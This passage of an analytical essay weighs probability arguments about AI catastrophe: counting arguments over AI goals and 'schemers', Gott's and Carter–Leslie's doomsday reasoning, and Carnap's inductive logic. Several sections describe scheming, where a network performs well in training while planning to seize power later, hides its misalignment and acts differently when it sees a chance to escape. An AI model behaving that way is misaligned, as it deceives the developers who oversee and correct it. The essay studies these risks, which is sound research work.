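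## Counting the goals an AI could have

One of the four survival stories is that extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. Many people who worry about AI would consider 50% far too high a default for that story. Their reason is often an argument about how many goals there are:

1. A very capable AI system could have any of an enormous number of goals.
2. Humans would survive the pursuit of only a few of them.
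3. We have no good reason to think that training favours those few.
4. So the system will probably have a goal whose pursuit humans would not survive.

This is a counting argument, which infers that something is probable because there are more possibilities of that kind.

The first premise usually rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* collects similar statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky points out that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so any claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is a good argument that dangerous goals are possible, but to conclude that they are probable we also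 need the third premise, which applies the principle of indifference to goals.

Gyges compares the counting argument to one that creationists make about proteins. They calculate that a working protein is very unlikely to assemble by chance, and conclude that evolution is impossible. But natural selection isn't random, and new proteins are usually small changes to old ones. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from existing systems, and train them on data that humans produced, rather than drawing minds at random. The comparison is a good reason to reject any count that ignores selection, but we would have to study training to find out whether it selects for safe goals.

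### How few goals are safe?

Bostrom counts even harmless-sounding goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, as dangerous because of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. A system whose only goal was to calculate pi could still use unlimited resources, and might have reason to get rid of anyone who could switch it off.

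Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, breaks this reasoning into steps: an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first step but argues that neither of two leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal supports the second.

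Even if that claim is true, an agent may have stronger reasons to do something else. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with most people's aims, yet few of us try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by amassing resources first.

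Gallow also does something that few people who talk about "most goals" attempt, and defines what it would mean to draw a goal at random. A goal is represented by a function D that gives each possible world W a number, D(W), which is higher the more the agent likes that world. The draw meets three conditions:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- D(W) is as likely to be at least μ + x as it is to be at most μ − x.
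- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others.

Suppose this agent faces a single decision between acts with different consequences. For any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. If there are n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. If there are four acts and only one spares humanity, the agent has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it.

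An AI with random goals is still more likely to make some choices than others. If the values of D(W) follow a bell curve, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration, three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. In decisions with several stages, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping more choices open, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

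The third condition is hard to accept. An agent that likes a world with a trillion paperclips will presumably also like one with a trillion and one. People who worry about AI mostly have goals like this in mind, where more of something is always better and resources can be used to produce more of it. Almost none of the goals in Gallow's draw are like this. A random agent choosing between killing us and sparing us is 50% likely to prefer killing us on Gallow's measure, but the probability could be close to 100% on a measure that includes mostly goals like making paperclips. Either measure could be described as covering all goals, so the second premise has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

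An AI might also want power, but not enough to cause extinction. Cappelen and colleagues point out that states seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. This is less reassuring about permanent loss of control than about extinction.

### Carlsmith's two versions

The most careful counting argument, in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), concerns a narrower event. Carlsmith asks whether training will produce "schemers", systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer could fail or never get its chance, so the probability of scheming differs from the probability of catastrophe. But Carlsmith considers scheming the scariest form of misalignment, because schemers would actively try to hide their misalignment.

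A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights in many small steps that tend to increase its reward, a score for good performance. Suppose they reward it for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the network needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. Any of these goals gives it the same reason to collect coins for now, since doing so may keep its developers from changing the goal before it can act on it.

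The possible networks that earn high reward therefore include more schemers than non-schemers. Under Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument, this means we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

The strict argument improves on the general one because it counts only networks that do well in training. Training selects for these networks, much as a factory selects the rare arrangement of car parts that makes a working car. According to the strict argument, schemers would still outnumber the other networks after this selection.

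But Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict version, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the networks being counted. Schemers as a class may differ from non-schemers in ways that affect training. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can halve the number of possibilities, 100 extra steps could offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

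Training can overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 only if something about scheming puts a network at a disadvantage. By assumption, schemers and non-schemers both earn high reward, and if each training step eliminates half of each group, the odds stay the same however many steps there are. Carlsmith thinks scheming might be a disadvantage because a schemer has to use part of its computation on its plans, and regards this as a key source of hope.

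Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a network to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training won't select a schemer. This reasoning depends on the number of possible goals but doesn't convert that number into a probability. A network might also perform well because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith doesn't think this possibility deserves similar weight, since it requires one peculiar goal.

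Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled, and worries that it may seem persuasive mainly because so many people in the field already take scheming seriously. It also permits a wide range of credences, since 5% and 50% are both substantial. Considering all the arguments together, Carlsmith gives a credence of about 25% that training goal-directed and sufficiently sophisticated AI with methods like those of 2023 would produce schemers, though he describes such numbers as coming from the gut.

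### Why don't networks overfit?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the logic of the strict argument, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

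Their example is adding two four-digit numbers. It comes from Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who studied how performance on this task changes with the amount of training data. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100 million possible inputs. The sum can take 19,999 values. The number of functions from inputs to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

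Belrose and Pope consider a network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. They report that the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for standard software to compute, but we can put a limit on it with logarithms. There are at most 2ᴺ ways to choose which of N new problems a function gets right, and the chance of getting any particular half of them right by luck is 19,999^(−N/2). With N just under 100 million, the share is below one in 10^184,000,000. If training drew at random from the functions that fit, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise.

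The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions, most of them bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

Networks can compute the bad functions, so we can't leave them out of the count as impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. The bad networks often have weights close to those of the good one, but ordinary training avoids them.

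This is a decisive objection to counting functions and treating them as equally likely. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy argument, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, and anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight for that reason would have been wrong.

### Are goals basic enough to count?

Belrose and Pope say both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which they reject. They then consider someone who accepts Huemer's version of the principle, which applies only to variables that explain the others. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, this person can be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions, and so could reject the parody but keep the argument about scheming.

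To do so, they have to treat goals as basic, a view that Belrose and Pope call "goal realism". This view fits a network in which one part stores a goal and another part works out how to achieve it, so that replacing the stored goal would redirect all of the network's abilities. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce this arrangement. A part that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for the current one. Engineers also generally get better results from training a whole network for a task than from assembling it out of reusable parts.

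Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any general way. In their example, a language model proposes operation plans for a hospital and a classifier picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system can choose among more plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier rather than to start blackmailing the hospital. For instance, it might have the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

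These are good reasons to doubt that a network has a separate compartment for its goal, and Carlsmith also thinks its goals will probably be messier than that. But a messy goal can still explain behaviour. We can explain why someone bought a ticket to New York by saying they want to go there, without assuming their brain has a compartment for destinations. We may need to explain the behaviour of an AI system that makes long plans in the same way.

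Even so, under Huemer's restriction we can't stop at goals, because a network's initial weights, training data and training method in turn explain its goals. Developers choose the initial weights at random, usually from a uniform distribution or a bell curve. Someone who follows Huemer should therefore start with the initial weights and work out what training does to them. They wouldn't need the principle of indifference, because the developers' random number generator already determines the probabilities of the initial weights.

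### Restaurants and hindsight

Carlsmith answered the parody with an example. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91% if we treat the restaurants as equally likely and 33% if we treat the cuisines as equally likely. Giving each method equal weight yields 62%. It would be strange to be confident that he ate something else.

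Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten cinemas for every golf course. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but it still seems reasonable to consider the number of restaurants when guessing where he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, we can learn that networks don't overfit and still have no idea whether training favours schemers.

The example is a good argument that numbers can matter even when we aren't sure how. But it works as well as it does because we already know how people divide up restaurants. If we lumped Mexican and Indian food together as "other", the 33% would become 50%. There is no customary way to divide up AI goals.

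Another reply is that the parody relies on hindsight. Before the success of deep learning, many researchers expected networks with more weights than training examples to overfit, and without experiments they could not be sure this was wrong. It also took deliberate work to find methods that generalise well. Someone who gave overfitting a high probability at the time could have been reasonable though mistaken, and we may now be in the same position with scheming.

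This defends what people believed before the experiments. How far we should now revise those beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if training produces schemers divided by their probability if it doesn't. A schemer would also do well on new examples for as long as it thought good performance served its plan. Ordinary tests should therefore show good generalisation whether or not training produces schemers, so the ratio is close to one. To lower someone's credence in scheming, Belrose and Pope need evidence that whatever makes networks generalise also makes schemers less likely.

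Belrose and Pope briefly offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This argument about training is relevant, though signs that are subtle in the input may not stay subtle inside a network that has learned to detect them. Based on several such points and their criticism of counting, Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. In odds, Carlsmith's 25% is 333 times as high, although the two estimates assume slightly different conditions. The parody can't account for this gap, because discovering that an argument for scheming is bad only returns us to the credence we had without it, and we would need evidence against scheming to go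 lower.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Some defenders of counting arguments say they never meant to count functions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made such arguments about scheming, agrees that counting functions is unsound. He wants to count the settings of a network's weights that implement each function. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

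A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose programs are strings of 20 bits, and any bits left over after a program ends have no effect. A program that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, strings implement it. A program that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 strings do. If we draw strings at random, we will get the shorter program 1,024 times as often. Memorising every training example takes a lot of bits, while a general rule for addition takes few. Counting strings can therefore predict generalisation where counting functions predicts overfitting. (The same idea underlies the universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs.)

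Some evidence suggests that real networks behave like this. For each estimate in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random weights, and counted how often training produced each function. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites this work as evidence that training roughly resembles drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data.

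Counting weights avoids the parody, but it doesn't show that schemers are more numerous. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that they would be, because a schemer can have any goal and so doesn't need the bits that a helpful network uses to specify its goal. In the commenter's example, "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits come next is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness".

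Carlsmith estimates how large this saving could be. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the network. Any capable network also needs these concepts to understand the world, whatever its goal, so aiming at one of them may add very little complexity. A schemer also needs some way of planning its deception, so it could be more complicated overall even if its goal is simpler.

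Another commenter asks what counting contributes once we weigh possibilities by their simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%. The same commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the problem went away. Countless strange goals would have fitted either set of levels, but the system learned a simple one each time. That is some reason to think developers can influence what a system learns. However, this system had the wrong goal before the researchers thought of moving the coin, and it could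 not have deceived them.

### Rare under almost any measure?

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. In the paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how the chord is chosen. Similarly, we can't say how likely a random goal is to be dangerous until we know what process produces it. Different ways of describing the possible minds can exaggerate the share of different kinds of minds, much as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

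A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. There may be many reasonable measures over goals, but friendly goals are rare on almost all of them. A measure that made friendly goals common would have to include very specific information about what humans want.

The reply appeals to "almost all measures", so it counts measures where the original argument counted goals, and we can again ask why we should treat the measures as equally likely. The first participant made this objection and gave an example. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, since most might produce little more than a mass of brain tissue. Yet most animals that intelligent do have legs, because evolution doesn't choose sequences at random.

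Despite this objection, the commenter is right that training can produce friendly goals only if something in it distinguishes them from the alternatives. Developers supply some of this information by training on vast amounts of human writing and then rewarding behaviour that people approve of. This may or may not be enough to get the right goal, but a measure that leaves it out doesn't reflect what training produces.

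The commenter seems to accept much of this. Using purely illustrative numbers, the commenter gave a randomly chosen superintelligent network about a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, then raised this to roughly 20% for one built from a model trained on ordinary data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The final figure depends almost entirely on beliefs about training rather than on the count.

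Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, would behave almost exactly like the trained model. The probability was about one in 10^360,000,000, yet training produced this network. A chance of 1 in 10^9999 that a random network is friendly would therefore be no reason to think that training can't produce a friendly one.

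It is more useful to compare networks that do equally well in training. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one like Goldstein's. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region of the possible weights, and the difference showed up even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. A random draw of weights would therefore favour the network that generalises, whereas counting functions gives the opposite result. The estimates are uncertain because they infer the size of a region with millions of dimensions from measurements in a limited number of directions. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method can eventually help detect scheming, but their experiments didn't compare schemers with other networks.

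## Arguments from humanity's place in time

Some symmetry arguments rely only on how long humanity has existed, or how many people have been born, and on the assumption that our place in that history is nothing special. They therefore need no facts about AI.

### From the Berlin Wall to humanity

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of one such argument in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott assumed that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's history would be over and its future would be three times as long as its past, while at the end its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance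 of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

For 95% confidence, we use the middle 95% of the history, which leaves out the first fortieth and the last. At one end of this range, 1/40 of the history is over and 39/40 is still to come. At the other end it is the reverse. If t_p is the length of the past and t_f the length of the future, there is a 95% chance that

t_p / 39 < t_f < 39 × t_p.

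*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) applies this argument to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and finds a 95% chance that our species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. By the same reasoning, the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). This makes the probability of extinction by 2100, from any cause, about 0.04%.

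However, the human population has grown so much that a random human is likely to live late in our history, not at a random moment of it. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, therefore says the argument should count births instead of years. If 100 billion people have been born so far, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion future births. At about today's rate of 130 million births a year, that is between 20 years and 30,000 years, and the argument gives a probability of about 9% for extinction by 2100.

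This is over 200 times the figure from counting years. As with the cube factory, the answer depends on which quantity we spread our credence over. If the total risk were 0.04%, every estimate from the middle half of the tournament's AI experts would be too high, whereas a total risk of 9% would be consistent with most of them.

### Six old dogs

Gott has tested the 95% interval many times. On the day the argument appeared in print in 1993, 44 plays and musicals were running in and around Broadway. By the time of the 2007 paper, 40 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits. The interval was also right for about 94.6% of the world leaders in power on the day of publication.

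These are good results for groups chosen without regard to age, but they don't show that the rule works for a particular case whose age we know. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old woman a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

Caves, a physicist, collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of a university department. Six were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six a 50% chance of reaching twice its age, so Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied only to a random dog from the whole sample. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and Gott would have lost every bet.

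The paper also explains what went wrong. Before we learn something's age, we have a prior over its total duration. Let Π(t) be the prior probability that it lasts at least t years. Learning its age rules out all shorter durations but gives us no reason to change the relative probabilities of the longer ones. The probability that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is then

Π((1 + Y) × t_p) / Π(t_p).

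This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that the prior density is proportional to 1/t². The interval therefore depends on a particular prior, which the assumption that we live at a random moment doesn't supply.

Caves accepts this prior for things with no identifiable time scale. It is the wrong prior for a dog, because we know how long dogs live. Gott argues that we have no statistics on how long intelligent species last, so a prior without a scale is the best available for humanity. But we have other relevant information. Bostrom imagines a terrorist with a truck full of explosives who is about to destroy Stonehenge. This person would be foolish to infer from Stonehenge's age of several millennia that it will last for centuries more. Someone who thinks AI is a new and serious danger to humanity has a similar reason to reject Gott's interval.

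### Carter and Leslie's version

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that can take such information into account, because it starts from an explicit prior. We can illustrate it with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. Drawing that number is 100,000 times as likely from the small urn, so the chosen urn is almost certainly the small one.

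In Carter and Leslie's argument, the balls are people and the number is a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births. Ours is about 100 billion. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and we give the smaller total a prior of 1%. If we are equally likely to have any birth rank, the probability of having ours is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so

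posterior odds = 1/99 × 1,000 = 1,000/99,

which is a probability of about 91%.

The ratio is 1,000 for any birth rank up to 200 billion, so the exact rank doesn't matter here. Bostrom puts it at 60 billion, and the online post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* puts it at about 100 billion.

The choice of totals matters much more, and the argument includes no rule for choosing them. If the larger total were 2 trillion, the likelihood ratio would be only 10, and the 1% prior would rise to 9%.

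Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts our probabilities and doesn't show that humanity will end soon. Someone whose prior for the smaller total is 1 in 100,000 ends up at about 1%, while someone who starts at 1% ends up at 91%. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to prefer one of these priors to the other.

### Who counts as an observer?

The argument assumes that we are equally likely to have any birth rank. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) traces this to the "self-sampling assumption", that each of us should reason as if we were a random member of a reference class of observers. The class might contain all humans, all intelligent beings or some narrower group, so we face another version of the reference class problem.

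A narrow enough class removes the shift. Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* (2002) describes a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person, who has a black beard. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates two people, one with a black beard and the other with a white one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their own beard.

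Suppose you see that your beard is black, and your reference class includes everyone in both hours. Half of these person-hours belong to someone who knows they have a black beard if the coin landed tails, but only a quarter do if it landed heads. You should lower your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, just as Carter and Leslie favour the smaller total. But if the class includes only people who know they have a black beard, everyone in it sees what you see whether the coin lands heads or tails, and your credence stays at 1/2. Similarly, our birth rank is no evidence of a small total if we compare ourselves only with people who have the same information about their place in history. Bostrom argues that the choice of class is not entirely arbitrary, but that rational people may still disagree about it.

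Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the choice doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They consider widening it from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus *Homo*. Let N_S be the total number of *Homo sapiens* and N_H the total for the genus. Then

1/N_H = (N_S/N_H) × (1/N_S).

The probability on the wider class equals the probability on the narrower class times our species' share of the genus. On this view, our birth rank is evidence about both that share and the total, and widening the class only adds another unknown.

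This works if our beliefs about the share and the total are independent, but here they can't be, because the other human species are extinct and every additional *Homo sapiens* increases our share. If, for illustration, the other species had 200 billion members, the rival totals for the genus would be 400 billion and 200.2 trillion, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 500. If we added a quadrillion other creatures whose number doesn't depend on our future, the ratio would be about 1.2, and a 1% prior would hardly change. The reference class therefore affects what we conclude about humanity, even when it is very large.

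### Evidence from existing at all

Another way to avoid the shift is to count our existence as evidence. Under the "self-indication assumption", my existence favours hypotheses with more observers, other things being equal. A world with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many observers as one with 200 billion, so my existence favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000. My birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the 1% prior stays at 1%. Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated list of papers, traces the idea to Dennis Dieks and lists a 1994 paper by Kopf, Krtouš and Page that shows that the two factors cancel.

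The main objection is that the assumption makes us too confident about the universe. If two theories of cosmology fit the data equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the assumption would make us almost certain of that theory without another experiment. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. Ken Olum accepts this consequence and has defended the assumption anyway.

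Brewer and colleagues find the same problem in a related method by Radford Neal, which uses only the fact that someone with all the reasoner's memories exists somewhere. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell. She assigns log-uniform priors to the chance that life arises on a suitable planet and the chance that life there leads to conscious observers. On Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

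Their own method therefore multiplies the probability that Alice exists by the probability that she is the observer selected from everyone who exists. For the doomsday argument, they treat Alice's birth rank as part of who she is. Only one position in history could be hers, so once the population is large enough to include that position, adding more people doesn't make her more likely to exist. Her chance of being selected is still 1/N, where N is the total number of people, so the likelihood ratio of 1,000 remains. They call the effect of 1/N modest, which is accurate when the prior is strong or the rival totals are close.

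Refusing to count existence as evidence has strange consequences too. Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve know they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant, and none otherwise. On the self-sampling assumption, they are very unlikely to be the first two of billions, so Eve should conclude that her chance of becoming pregnant is less than one in a billion, whatever she knows about human reproduction. This seems at least as hard to accept as the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Yet the choice between the two assumptions determines whether the smaller total has a probability of 91% or 1%.

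### Many priors at once

Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, keeps the assumption that we are equally likely to have any birth rank, but objects to using a single prior for the total number of humans who will ever live. With a log-uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that the total is at most 20 times our own rank. Benétreau-Dupin thinks ignorance can't justify such a prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the total should instead have an imprecise credence, which the paper represents as a set of priors that fall at different rates. An upper limit would count as a prediction only if every prior in the set gave the same limit.

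The paper uses priors proportional to 1/N^γ, with γ greater than 1, and concludes that the 95% limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. This is a mistake. Multiplying such a prior by the likelihood 1/N gives

P(total ≤ x) = 1 − (r/x)^γ,

so the 95% limit is 20^(1/γ) × r, which never exceeds 20r. These priors still agree on a prediction.

The conclusion can still be reached with other priors that the paper allows, such as one that is almost flat up to some enormous number M and then falls to zero. Its 95% limit is about r × (M/r)^0.95. If the set includes such priors for every M, no limit satisfies them all and the argument yields no prediction. Someone who rules out very large values of M will still get a prediction, but the limit will come from that decision and not from their birth rank.

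### What would follow for AI

Even if we accept the self-sampling assumption, use all humans as the reference class and agree that the smaller total has a probability of 91%, that is the probability that humanity ends early from any cause. Bostrom sets the prior by considering meteor impacts, nuclear war and self-replicating machines together. Our birth rank is equally likely whether an asteroid or an AI system ends humanity after 200 billion people have been born, so it isn't evidence for one cause over the other.

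To get a probability of AI catastrophe, we need to know how much of the original 1% came from AI. If it was a tenth, AI accounts for about 9 percentage points of the 91%. If it was nine-tenths, AI accounts for about 82. Two people can accept every step of the doomsday argument and still disagree this much because they started with different estimates of AI's share of the risk.

The smaller total also doesn't imply extinction this century, because it allows another 100 billion births, which would take almost 800 years at the current rate. The argument doesn't cover catastrophes in which humans permanently lose control but survive.

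If AI systems count as observers, the argument could even lower the probability of a catastrophe in which they replace us. A future where they eventually number in the trillions would contain a very large total number of observers, so our early place in history would be evidence against it.

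## Carnap's continuum of inductive methods

No technology has wiped out humanity, so anyone who uses earlier technologies as a reference class for AI has a count of zero catastrophes and needs a rule for turning that count into a credence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on rules of this kind from 1942 until his death in 1970. He started from symmetry requirements and at first hoped to narrow the possible rules down to one, but he ended up with an infinite family.

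### Sixteen states and five structures

To illustrate Carnap's method, suppose a world contains just four dangerous technologies, a, b, c and d, and each either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. A state description specifies which technologies cause a catastrophe, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A structure description specifies only how many do, from 0 to 4, so there are five.

We can apply the principle of indifference to either list:

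| Catastrophes | Number of states | Probability of each state if all states are equally likely | Probability of each state if all structures are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Now suppose that a, b and c have turned out to be harmless. Only two states remain possible. Either d is harmless too, or d alone causes a catastrophe. If all states are equally likely, the probability that d causes a catastrophe is

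(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/16) = 1/2.

If all structures are equally likely, the state with no catastrophes has a probability of 1/5. The state in which only d causes one has a probability of 1/20, because it shares its structure's 1/5 with three other states. The probability that d causes a catastrophe is then

(1/20) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 1/5.

If we give states equal weight, seeing three harmless technologies doesn't change the probability that the fourth will be harmless, and seeing three thousand wouldn't change it for the next. Giving structures equal weight lets us learn from experience because it makes worlds in which the technologies are alike more probable. With four technologies, the world with no catastrophes starts out six times as probable as any particular world with two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap proposed equal weight on structures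 in 1950 but did not claim that it was the only adequate choice.

### Exchangeability

Both ways of assigning probabilities meet two conditions that Carnap wanted every inductive method to meet. Regularity requires every state to have a probability above zero, so that we don't rule any out before looking at the evidence. Exchangeability, which Carnap called symmetry, requires states with the same number of catastrophes to have the same probability, regardless of which technologies caused the catastrophes or in what order.

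Carnap's argument for exchangeability is that if we have evidence only about technologies a and b, we have no more reason to expect a catastrophe from c than from d. He accepted that this holds only if we know nothing that distinguishes the technologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a person's actual credences, which draw on everything they have learned, can be rational without being symmetric. We know a lot about how nuclear weapons differ from printing presses, and how AI differs from both. Someone who treats them as exchangeable has to set this knowledge aside and bring it back later as evidence.

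These conditions leave a great deal of freedom. An exchangeable method for four technologies can give the five structures any probabilities that add up to 1. If w₀ is the probability of no catastrophes and w₁ the probability of exactly one, then after three harmless technologies the probability of a catastrophe from the fourth is

(w₁/4) / (w₀ + w₁/4).

This is 1.1% when w₀ is 90% and w₁ is 4%, and 96% when w₀ is 1% and w₁ is 96%. Regularity allows both values because it excludes only 0 and 1.

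In the 96% case, a run of harmless technologies makes a catastrophe more likely. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, compares this pattern to Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger without a shot makes the next pull more dangerous. The pattern can't occur if the series could continue forever and our credences would remain exchangeable however long it became. De Finetti's theorem then implies that our credences must match those of someone who thinks each case has the same unknown chance of the outcome, independently of the other cases, and who has a prior over that chance.

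Giving structures equal weight corresponds to a uniform prior over the unknown chance, and giving states equal weight corresponds to certainty that the chance is 1/2. Any other prior over the chance also gives an exchangeable method. By de Finetti's theorem, then, how to learn from past technologies depends on which prior to have over their rate of catastrophe, and exchangeability doesn't determine that prior.

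### Johnson's postulate

The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson introduced exchangeability before Carnap used it, in a 1924 passage that Carnap read, took notes on and apparently forgot. In a posthumous article, Johnson also introduced the extra assumption that leads to Carnap's best-known formula. *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) fills the gaps in Johnson's proof.

Suppose each case can have one of several outcomes. Under Johnson's sufficientness postulate, the probability that the next case has a given outcome depends only on how many cases there have been and how many of them had that outcome, not on how the rest divide among the other outcomes.

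To see what follows, compare two records that differ in a single case, which is of kind 1 in one record and kind 2 in the other. By the postulate, every other kind has the same probability on both records. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, whatever kind 1 gains from the extra case, kind 2 loses. By repeating the comparison with other kinds and other counts, we find that each additional case of any kind raises that kind's probability by the same amount. For a series of a given length, the probability is therefore a straight-line function of the count. Exchangeability connects the lines for series of different lengths, and the result is

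P(the next case has the outcome) = (s + λγ) / (n + λ).

Here s of the n cases so far had the outcome, and γ is its probability before any cases. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much weight the prior keeps against the observed frequency. We can see this by rewriting the formula as a weighted average:

n/(n + λ) × s/n + λ/(n + λ) × γ.

A prior with λ = 10 is equivalent to having already seen ten cases, a share γ of which had the outcome. After ten real cases, the prior and the observed frequency have equal weight.

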